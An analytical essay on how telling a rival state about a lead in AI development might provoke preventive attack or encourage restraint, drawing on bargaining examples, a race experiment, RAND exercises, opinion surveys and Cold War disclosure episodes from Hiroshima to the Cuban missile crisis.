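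Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both in a world that relies on threats of sabotage and in one where a US national project races for dominance, and as low under an international agreement to halt dangerous development. These ratings are their own judgements, and both work for MIRI, which favours a halt. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already in conflict with the United States, so the strikes are weak evidence of whether a state would start a conflict to stop an AI project.

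*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to the MAIM proposal, would replace threats of preventive attack with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first. They want the US AI industry to withstand disruption better, so that rivals have less to gain from attacking and American progress can continue. Resilience could mean spreading work across many protected data centres, as the RAND report on preventive attack recommends.

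Making the leader resilient is almost the opposite of MAIM, which restrains the leader by keeping it vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings that states will not fortify their data centres. A resilient leader is safer from attack but freer to bid for dominance, so resilience makes sense for people who fear war more than they fear the leader's project. In the earlier example, if protection cut the laggard's present chance of winning from 40% to 20%, fighting now would be worth 10% instead of 30%, and the laggard would have no reason to attack.

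But resilience takes time to build. If the laggard learns that the work will be finished next year, it may see this year as its last chance to strike. A leader following this strategy would do better to protect its data centres before it reveals a breakthrough.

### Early, late and too late

The same example can show how the timing of a disclosure matters. Suppose the laggard expects to settle for 40% of the prize if no breakthrough comes within a year, and for 15% if one does. Waiting is then worth 40% of the prize minus 25 percentage points times the chance of a breakthrough.

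| When the news arrives | Chance of a breakthrough within a year | Value of waiting | Value of fighting | Laggard's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 37.5% | 30% | Wait and negotiate |
| Just before the breakthrough | 80% | 20% | 30% | Attack |
| After the breakthrough | Already happened | 15% at most | −5% | Accept what the leader offers |

The lagging state switches from waiting to attacking when it thinks the chance of a breakthrough is above 40%. News that raises its estimate from 10% to 30% leaves it willing to talk, but news that raises it from 30% to 50% could start a war.

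Early news also leaves time to work out an agreement. Suppose the two sides need a year to agree on inspections and the lagging state needs three months to prepare sabotage. With 18 months' notice, the lagging state can try talks first and still have time to prepare sabotage if they fail. With six months' notice, it has time only for sabotage, and with one month's notice it has time for neither. These durations are invented, but force will usually take less time to arrange than a treaty that both sides can check.

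Very short notice does not always lead to violence. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States discovered Soviet missiles before all of them were ready to fire, and the two governments reached a settlement within two weeks. Both governments knew the missiles were there, so they could bargain over them. Rivals in AI might spend that time arguing about what the leader had built.

Automated AI research could greatly shorten the notice a lagging state gets. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of AI development into a year. A state that thought it had six months' notice at the old pace would then have about 18 days. If the leading state discloses such a system only once it works well, there may be too little time left for talks.

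The danger is smaller if power shifts gradually. Mueller assumes that states will need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely into their armed forces and economies. In that case, the laggard's chance of winning a war does not collapse as soon as the leader finishes training a model, and there is still time to negotiate even if the laggard learns of the breakthrough afterwards. Katzke and Futerman argue that a slow shift also lets the losing side see the result coming and gives it longer to prepare an attack. But it gives followers more chance to copy the leader and catch up too, which makes an attack less attractive.

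A leader that fears an attack may be tempted to say nothing until its breakthrough is complete, when the laggard can do little except accept its terms. But the laggard can foresee this and may start to treat silence as a sign of danger. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, studies bargaining in which one state can observe another's advancing nuclear programme only imperfectly. A lagging state in an AI race would be in a similar position. Without fresh information, it would have to guess how close the leader was, and its estimate might pass the 40% mark and lead it to attack while the breakthrough was still years away. Early disclosure can prevent such an attack if the laggard believes it.

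War remains a risk after the leader reaches AGI. Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The example illustrates a possible reason. After the breakthrough, the leader has a 95% chance of winning a war, and fighting is worth 85% of the prize to it. If the laggard then caught up enough to restore its 40% chance of winning, it would concede no more than 70% of the prize. The leader would therefore rather fight than let the laggard catch up. A lagging state that revealed it was only months from its own AGI could provoke an attack, so it might hide its progress for the same reason that a leader hides a breakthrough.

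## How do people behave in experiments when they learn they are behind?

In the models above, each side weighs its options coolly, whether the result is a pause or an attack. Experiments can show how people actually behave when they are losing a race. A test of disclosure would need to tell some lagging competitors about the gap and keep it from others, but no experiment appears to have done this. The closest one is a game in which strangers race in pairs and always know who is ahead.

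### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players in a pair chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

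Unsafe also earned more points in the round itself:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player in front at the end won a further 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 90% group who had played Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

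Players had good reason to fear being even half a step behind. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins outright and can expect about 99 points even in the 90% group, while the other gets 8.6.

### The planned tests found no effect

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time from the second round on. They also expected people who liked risky gambles to choose Unsafe more often, but found no sign of this.

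The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than either of the other groups. This suggests that danger makes people more careful up to a point, but the groups took part at different times and came from different populations. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer significant.

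Players who already faced a serious danger did not become more careful when the danger was 50% larger. This result offers little encouragement to a government that hopes to restrain its rival with a warning.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Patterns found in this exploratory way are weaker evidence than a successful preregistered test, because researchers who can choose what to analyse after seeing the data are more likely to mistake a coincidence for a real effect.

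The clearest pattern is that players copied their rivals. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. For example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. This is some evidence that rivals can respond to visible restraint with restraint.

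The evidence on race position is much weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those further ahead were less likely to play Unsafe. This effect was significant in a regression that included each player's first-round choice (p = 0.048), but not in one without it (p = 0.113). Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong less than one time in twenty.

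The direction of the effect also depends on what the players had just done. Adding up the coefficients from the first of these regressions gives the following estimates:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe for each step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both played Unsafe | +23% |

The estimates are imprecise, though the contrast between the first and third rows is significant (p = 0.011). Being behind was associated with more Unsafe play after mutual restraint, but apparently with slightly less after mutual recklessness. In the simpler regressions, which assume that the effect of position doesn't depend on the previous round, players further ahead were if anything slightly more reckless. The paper's title therefore claims more than its data support.

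The effect of a player's position is hard to separate from the effect of temperament, partly because all players started level and could get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than their rivals. The players in front had therefore already shown that they would take risks.

The copying result is also somewhat doubtful. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, both copying (p = 0.057) and position (p = 0.064) fall just short of significance.

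To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which strategies that earn more become more common. Two of its four strategies always make the same move. The other two copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When earnings strongly influence which strategies spread and the maximum risk is 90%, the copier that starts with Safe does best, so mutual restraint can survive if the danger is high enough. But the model fits the experiment best when earnings have very little influence. None of the strategies responds to race position, so the model does not test whether falling behind makes players reckless.

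### What the players already knew

Every player could see both positions, both previous moves and how much risk each side had built up. Because this information never varied, the experiment provides some evidence about how people behave when they are behind, but none about the effect of finding out. Players who fell behind saw it happen, whereas a lagging state might discover a gap that had been growing in secret for a year.

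A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, and the loser could not suffer one. A player who was sure to lose could therefore play Unsafe at no risk and collect more points in every round. If an accident could hurt both sides, as it could with advanced AI, that player would have a reason to stop playing Unsafe. The game may make laggards look more reckless than they would be in a race where the danger is shared.

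The players were individuals with an average age of 28, and they spent about 20 minutes competing for a bonus of at most £5. A government decides more slowly and has to satisfy its generals, companies and allies. It can also negotiate with its rival or attack it, which the players could not do.

### An experiment that would vary the news

A proper test of disclosure would give one player in each pair a head start, chosen by lot, so that being ahead was no longer a sign of past recklessness. Some head starts would be small and others large, and all players would know that both were possible. The researchers would then randomly assign each pair to one of three conditions:

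- Neither player learns the size of the gap.
- Only the laggard learns it.
- Both learn it, and each knows that the other has.

An accident by either player would wipe out the earnings of both. Players could still see each other's moves, since these would show only changes in the gap, not its size at the start.

Comparing the first two conditions would show how the laggard responds to the news. Comparing the second and third would show the effect of the leader knowing that the laggard has been told. The simplest race models predict that when both players know the gap, a small gap will make them more reckless and a large one will make the leader act more safely. Another version could delay when players see each other's moves, to test how quickly they need to detect cheating. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend adding transparency and monitoring to the game.

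Such a study would need about 870 pairs, five times as many as Fernández Domingos and Han analysed. This assumes that learning the gap has about as large an effect as the difference between the 10% group and the other two, which was roughly a third of a standard deviation. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size requires about 145 pairs for each of the six combinations of three conditions and two gap sizes. At Fernández Domingos and Han's rates of pay, the participants would cost at most about £12,000, but it would be much harder to recruit 1,740 people if they had to be government officials.

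### Exercises with officials and experts

Simulation exercises use more suitable players but give up most of the experimental control. The research organisation RAND runs two-hour exercises in which players advise the US president during a crisis over AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots. The players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading US company wanted government support because it had crossed a threshold it claimed was AGI.

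The players' advice depended on what they thought AGI would do. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who cared more about safety were willing to give up some of the US advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

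People therefore reacted to the same news in opposite ways, depending on how they judged the danger and the prize. This fits the models in which rivals slow down only if they think the risk outweighs the advantage of being first. It also suggests that a government should find out what its rival's officials believe about AGI before telling them how close it is. But these beliefs were not randomly assigned, so players who worried about safety may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected their advice.

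The players also had to judge whether China's 12-month timetable was realistic and whether the US company had really built AGI. They wanted the government to be able to assess such technical claims quickly. A lagging state that received a disclosure would face the same problem with less access to the evidence.

Two Moonshots has two large gaps as a test of disclosure. Every group received the news about China, so there was no uninformed group for comparison. The groups were also advising the United States, and they learned that China planned to sprint, not that it was already ahead.

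RAND could fill the first gap fairly easily. Girven, who works on the exercises, reports 52 runs across nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders among the players. That is about six runs per scenario, too few to split into informed and uninformed groups. But RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. If RAND ran a single scenario 60 times and changed one paragraph of the intelligence report in half of those runs, it would have a small experiment with experienced players.

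The tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising is closer to a real race because it has players on both sides, representing the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its published lessons come mainly from facilitators' observations over many games, not from comparing players who were told different things.

### Telling the public about a rival's progress

Survey experiments can randomise information cheaply, because the researchers only have to show different people different texts. The one that comes nearest to the question, in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, dates from 2019. GovAI told all of its American respondents that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

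- a call for heavy investment to stay ahead of China, quoting a senior official of the National Security Council
- a warning that the arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, quoting Elon Musk
- a similar warning, quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people

Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The article quoting Hawking gave much the same warning but had little effect, so either the wording and the messenger matter a great deal or one of the two results is due to chance. None of the articles gave the size of the gap. GovAI called for research into how accurate information about the two countries' capabilities would change opinion.

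In a June 2026 survey of US adults, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called the two even and 33% were unsure (Pew Research Center 2026, reported by Seth and Quaggin in the South China Morning Post). Most of the public in the leading country therefore does not know that it leads. An experiment could tell a random half of a similar sample that China is about six months behind, then ask everyone how much risk the United States should take to go faster.

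Existing polls offer little evidence on this question. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. People who were more familiar with AI rated it higher, but they were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. When Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* asked voters to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might get ahead. People can hold both views, and their answers depend on whether the question mentions a trade-off.

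Evidence from the lagging side is even scarcer. Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States on economic cooperation, not AI. The results support the idea that citizens of a declining power are more critical of cooperation than citizens of a rising one, because they worry that the other side will gain more. If the same holds for AI, news that China is catching up could reduce support for an agreement more in the United States than in China.

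A survey experiment on AI is feasible in China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered seven countries, including China and India, and asked people to choose between AI regulations with different features. Support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The study varied the rules, not what respondents knew about a rival's lead, but the same method would work for that too. However, the results would only show what Chinese citizens think. The decision to race or slow down is made by a much smaller group that pollsters can't reach.

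## What happened when states learned of a rival's lead in earlier technologies?

Archives and memoirs sometimes reveal, decades later, how the few officials who decided whether a state would race reacted to news of a rival's lead. The best-documented cases come from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each learned, or thought it had learned, that the other was ahead. A government that builds more weapons after hearing bad news might have built them anyway, so judging the effect of the news requires knowing what the government already knew and what other pressures it faced.

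### A secret that Stalin already knew

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before it was ready. According to CERN Courier, he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider openness with all nations as a basis for international control of atomic energy. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Churchill angrily refused.

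The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 limited Roosevelt's freedom to tell other countries about the bomb. Under it, neither the United States nor Britain could give a third party information about the bomb without the other's consent, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. The Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (1944) records that when Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park in September 1944, they rejected the idea of informing the world.

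Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime research, were closer to Bohr's view. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that they advised the Secretary of War to release selected information because they thought a free country could not keep the secret for long.

*Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb* points out that the security around the bomb project was directed at the Soviet Union as well as Germany. The Soviet Union still learned much about the project. Soviet spies reported on British bomb research in 1941, and others later sent designs from inside the American laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, inferred that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it. Stalin had a small bomb programme by 1943.

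At the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, eight days after the first American test, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not say that it was atomic. Truman recalled that Stalin showed no special interest and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. Marshal Zhukov, who was also at Potsdam, recalled Stalin talking afterwards about speeding up the Soviet programme.

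The larger change came after Hiroshima. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin had known for years that the Americans were working on a bomb, but he gave the Soviet project the highest priority only after he saw what the weapon could do to a city. A lagging state may therefore react sharply to a demonstration of a capability it has long known about.

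This episode cannot show how an uninformed rival would have reacted to the news, because the Soviet Union already knew about the bomb project. It also leaves Bohr's proposal untested. Telling Stalin in 1944 would have given him few new facts, but it would have opened talks before anyone had a bomb. The United States proposed international control in the 1946 Baruch Plan, but by then it had used two bombs, and it meant to keep its weapons until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. An earlier offer might have looked less one-sided, though Stalin distrusted his allies so much that he would probably have wanted his own bomb anyway.

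### Sputnik and the American response

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. Both countries had announced plans to launch one, so the United States knew it was in a race, but it did not know how close the Soviet Union was to winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Washington underestimated Soviet progress and that President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for Vanguard, the American satellite project. The United States was behind partly by choice, since the government had also turned down a request from the US Army's rocket team to launch a satellite sooner.

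Some officials saw an advantage in the news. Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told Eisenhower that the Soviets might have done the United States a favour by establishing that satellites could pass freely over other countries. The United States wanted the same freedom for its spy satellites.

The public and Congress were much more alarmed, and the government began to hurry. The first test of the complete Vanguard rocket was due in December, and the White House let it become a public attempt to match Sputnik. The rocket exploded on the launch pad. The Army's team put a satellite into orbit at the end of January 1958, four months after Sputnik. Later that year, Congress created NASA and funded science education.

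The worry also spread from satellites to weapons. A confidential briefing for business leaders in November 1957, published as the Committee for Economic Development's *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* (1958), included a talk on military production. One speaker, William Foster, had just helped to run the Gaither committee, which urged Eisenhower to spend much more on missiles and shelters. Eisenhower had set up the committee months before Sputnik, so the launch strengthened an existing campaign for military spending. It is hard to say how much of the later build-up Sputnik caused.

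The race to the Moon is an even less direct result. Kennedy committed the United States to it in May 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first man into space and a US-backed invasion of Cuba had failed at the Bay of Pigs.

### The missile gap

Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to carry a warhead to the United States, but not how many it had. Many Americans assumed it had a lot, and Khrushchev encouraged this belief by claiming that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) as early as 1959. By 1961, the United States had 40 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had four, according to figures that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite.

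*The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* argues that the belief in a missile gap, while it lasted, worsened tensions and contributed to the deployment of American missiles in Europe. Some of these went to Turkey, just across the Black Sea from the Soviet Union.

American officials learned they were ahead in missiles soon after Kennedy took office. In an interview with the broadcaster WGBH, Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's Deputy Secretary of Defense, dated the discovery to February or March 1961. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara embarrassed the White House when he mentioned it to reporters, because Kennedy had campaigned on a missile gap in the Soviets' favor. Gilpatric may have remembered the finding as firmer than it was. US intelligence agencies disagreed until September, when satellite photographs led them to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers.

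The United States kept building missiles after learning that it was ahead. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric describes an argument over how many Minuteman ICBMs to buy. The Air Force first wanted several thousand and later asked for 2,000. After months of dispute, Gilpatric and McNamara recommended 1,000. He thought the Air Force was partly motivated by the Navy's progress with Polaris, its submarine-launched missile. The Air Force persuaded the Secretary of Labor, who had visited the missile sites to settle strikes, to take its case to the President.

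The better estimates may have helped McNamara hold the number of missiles down to 1,000. But that was still up from 40, and the administration chose it after learning that the Soviet Union had very few. Rivalry between the Air Force and the Navy kept the build-up going after its original reason had disappeared.

### Telling Moscow that Washington knew

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric made the American lead public in a speech to business leaders. He said the United States had hundreds of bombers that could reach the Soviet Union, including 600 heavy ones, and could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. He also said the United States was speeding up deliveries of Polaris submarines and expanding its capacity to produce Minuteman missiles, according to the excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*.

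Kennedy read the speech beforehand, and his Secretary of State made changes to it. Gilpatric later told an American Archive interviewer that the administration wanted the speech to convince the Soviet Union that it was ready for any threat to West Berlin, and to persuade its NATO allies to strengthen their conventional forces.

Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. He learned from Gilpatric's speech that the Americans knew too and were willing to say so. *Kennedy spokesman* quotes Gilpatric as saying that Soviet secrecy was not tight enough to make the United States accept "the Kremlin boasts". The speech therefore ended Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missile strength, and he also learned from it that the gap was going to widen.

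Gilpatric's speech did not obviously make Khrushchev more cautious. Khrushchev had threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany by the end of 1961, which would have put Western access to Berlin in doubt, but he dropped this deadline on 17 October, four days before the speech. The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, responded to the speech with an angry attack on American policy.

### Did the speech help to put missiles in Cuba?

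In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964) links this decision to the balance of power. By autumn 1961, the CIA's analysts wrote, the Soviet leadership could see that the Americans knew they were ahead and meant to publicise and increase their lead. A Soviet source the analysts considered reliable said Khrushchev had decided by mid-January 1962 to do his best to redress the balance by the end of the year.

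He could not do this by building ICBMs, because Soviet industry was too slow. He did have plenty of shorter-range missiles, and from Cuba these could reach most American cities. The CIA's estimates show how much difference 40 launchers there would have made:

| | Soviet launchers at home | With 40 in Cuba | US ICBMs and Polaris missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1962 | Under 50 | None there yet | 110–125 |
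| End of 1962 | 60–70 | 100–110 | 130–150 |
| Mid-1963 | 125–175 | 165–215 | About 350 |

The missiles in Cuba would have brought the Soviet Union close to the American total for a few months. The United States would then have pulled far ahead again, and it had many more bombers throughout. A lagging state that cannot race to catch up may therefore look for a shortcut, which may be more dangerous than racing.

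Soviet accounts of why the missiles were sent to Cuba differ. Garthoff (1988), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that many Soviet officials privately conceded that the main purpose was to improve the Soviet strategic position. Sergo Mikoyan, whose father was one of the first leaders Khrushchev consulted, emphasised the wish to protect Cuba from an American invasion. That had been the official Soviet explanation since the day the crisis ended. According to HistoryNet, Khrushchev gave the same reason when he presented the idea to his Defence Council in May 1962.

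The Soviet wish to protect Cuba was probably genuine, but it does not fully explain the choice of weapons. Garthoff puts the final size of the Soviet force in Cuba at 42,000 men. That force could have inflicted heavy losses on an invader without missiles that could reach Washington.

Khrushchev had other motives too. The CIA's source said frustration over Berlin was the biggest reason Khrushchev wanted to redress the balance. Khrushchev also resented the American missiles in Turkey, and Garthoff describes Malinovsky pointing them out to him across the Black Sea in the spring of 1962.

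Finally, Khrushchev thought that Kennedy would back down. At the end of 1961, two months after Gilpatric gave a speech meant to show American resolve, Khrushchev told Soviet officials that Kennedy would do anything to prevent nuclear war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The speech gave good evidence of what the United States could do, but the number of bombers a country has doesn't show much about whether its president will use them.

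The speech was probably a minor cause. Khrushchev settled on Cuba about six months later, and the American build-up would have worried him even if Gilpatric had said nothing. But while the Americans believed his bluff, he could get some of the benefits of a large missile force without having one. Once they publicly stopped believing it, he needed real missiles quickly. The CIA's analysts wrote without access to Soviet archives and acknowledged that almost every question about Soviet motives had more than one possible answer.

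Khrushchev's secrecy made the crisis worse. Garthoff notes that the Soviet leaders never seriously considered stationing the missiles in Cuba openly, as the United States had done in Turkey. Kennedy's national security adviser and McNamara later agreed that an open Soviet agreement with Cuba would have been much harder to oppose.

### A disclosure about safety

During the same years the United States revealed a safety measure for its nuclear weapons, rather than how many it had. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a code. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed them in a public speech on arms control, so Soviet officials could easily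 learn of them.

The United States had a selfish reason to tell the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons. If a Soviet officer fired a missile without orders, Americans would die, so they were safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. None of the Soviet warheads in Cuba in October 1962 is known to have had one. Sharing the idea also wouldn't make Soviet bombs more powerful, and the Americans could explain it while keeping the design secret.

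The Soviet Union later fitted blocking devices to its own weapons. It is unclear how much the American disclosure influenced this, because Soviet leaders had always tightly controlled their warheads and had their own reasons to want better control. The disclosure seems to have done no harm. It set off no new competition, and nobody accused the United States of trying to intimidate its rival.

But locks can also encourage risk, because a government that trusts them may be willing to station more weapons abroad. Kennedy's order covered both the weapons already at NATO commands and those the United States had yet to send. Stafford and colleagues found the same problem with modest safety improvements in their race model.

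### How well the cases fit the race model

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four historical cases to illustrate their model, in which states trade safety for speed. They rate the risk that the lagging state took in each:

| What rivals know | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own capability | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | ICBM race: high risk |
| Both capabilities | Space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

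The pattern matches the model's predictions for a decisive race, but less closely than the table makes it look. The model predicts how careful states are when their capability is fixed, while most of the historical evidence is about how much they spent or how many weapons they built. For example, the fact that the United States bought a thousand missiles doesn't show whether it built them carelessly.

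The ICBM race also departs from the model's assumptions. In the model, states that do not know each other's capabilities still have a correct idea of how strong a rival is likely to be. The United States badly misjudged Soviet strength, partly because Khrushchev had lied, and the model does not include lying. The United States was also ahead in missiles when it thought it was behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. The American decision to buy 1,000 Minutemen after learning the truth makes that less likely.

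Better evidence for their argument comes from the Soviet side. They say the Soviet Union developed its missiles more slowly because it knew it was ahead, but the first Soviet ICBM took hours to fuel and needed an enormous launch site, which was reason enough to build only a few. The Soviet Union rushed to develop a replacement, and in October 1960 a prototype exploded on the pad while technicians were repairing it with its tanks full. Draining the fuel first would have been safer but slower. The explosion killed at least 74 people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces. As the model predicts, a state that privately knew how weak it was cut corners on safety.

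The space race supports the model only in part. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example of the dangers, but that happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon was over. Two accidents in 1967 are better examples. In January, three American astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal. In April, a Soviet cosmonaut died on the first crewed flight of the Soyuz spacecraft, after all three uncrewed tests had gone wrong. However, even though the race was close and very public, NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months after the fire while it redesigned its spacecraft, and it still reached the Moon first.

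South Africa is the weakest of the four cases. It built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that secrecy prevented a race with its rivals. But both superpowers knew a good deal about the programme. In August 1977 the Soviet Union spotted preparations for a test in the Kalahari desert and told the United States, and international pressure stopped the test. The superpowers did not race against South Africa because they already had thousands of weapons each, and its neighbours could not have built a bomb in any case. South Africa was not close in capability to any competitor, so it does not belong in the column for small gaps.

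Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the atomic bomb to show that races become more dangerous as progress becomes more certain. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. The uncertainty had shrunk by 1942, and American spending on the bomb grew to 0.4% of GDP by 1944. This fits the idea that greater decisiveness makes states hurry. But the United States had entered the Second World War in December 1941, which gave it a strong reason to hurry regardless.

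The bomb project also provides a counterexample to the model, in which a leader that learns its rival is far behind becomes more careful. The Americans had raced because they feared that Germany was close behind. In late 1944 they captured German papers showing that it was not, but the Manhattan Project did not slow down, and only one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned. The United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. A race leader usually has more than one reason to hurry, so learning that one rival is far behind may not slow it down.

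### When restraint followed

In most of these episodes, lagging states built more weapons after learning of a rival's strength. Hiroshima, Sputnik and Gilpatric's speech each showed a lagging state that its rival was ahead and still advancing, and none came with an offer it could accept in return for holding back.

The Cuban missile crisis shows that an offer can help persuade a lagging state to back down. The United States had much the same lead in October 1962 as when Gilpatric spoke a year earlier, but this time Kennedy combined a credible threat to attack with a promise not to invade Cuba if the missiles left. He also privately agreed to remove the American missiles from Turkey. The CIA estimated that Khrushchev accepted within about ten hours of receiving the proposal. The Soviet Union gave up the missiles in Cuba as a shortcut to closing the gap, but it still wanted to catch up, and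 by 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States.

A pause in nuclear testing had also begun with an offer, this time from the side that was behind. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. All three hurried through many more tests before stopping seven months later, much as the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model races to catch up before slowing down. The pause lasted nearly three years, even though the Americans were unsure they could detect small underground tests. It ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

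A lagging state may also have reasons to refuse openness. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviet Union refused within two weeks. The flights would have exposed the weakness that Khrushchev later hid with his boasts, so the Soviet Union had more to lose from them than the United States did. A race leader that proposes mutual transparency can expect the same objection.

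These cases suggest that a state leading a race should pair any news about its strength with an offer, and that it can share news about safety more freely, but the evidence for both conclusions is thin. Almost all the cases involve the same two states, and several are not independent. Sputnik fed the belief in a missile gap, the discovery that the gap was false led to Gilpatric's speech, and the speech may have contributed to the crisis in Cuba. Only one case is a clear example of a disclosure about safety, and its effect on Soviet practice is uncertain.

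The choice of cases also biases the evidence. Historians write most about disclosures that came before a crisis or a build-up, and seldom about briefings after which nothing happened. Governments tend to make offers when they expect their rivals to accept, so some of the restraint that followed might have happened without the offers.

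## What have governments done on learning of frontier AI advances?

People compare AlphaGo's victories at Go, a board game that originated in China, to the launch of Sputnik. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, three games to none. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which many people saw as a response to the defeats.

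### Did AlphaGo cause China's AI plan?

The best evidence that it did comes from two professors who had advised Beijing on AI. They said in 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had been a kind of Sputnik moment for officials. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later made the phrase popular. Officials also seem to have worried about how Ke Jie's match would look, since they stopped Chinese outlets from broadcasting it live.

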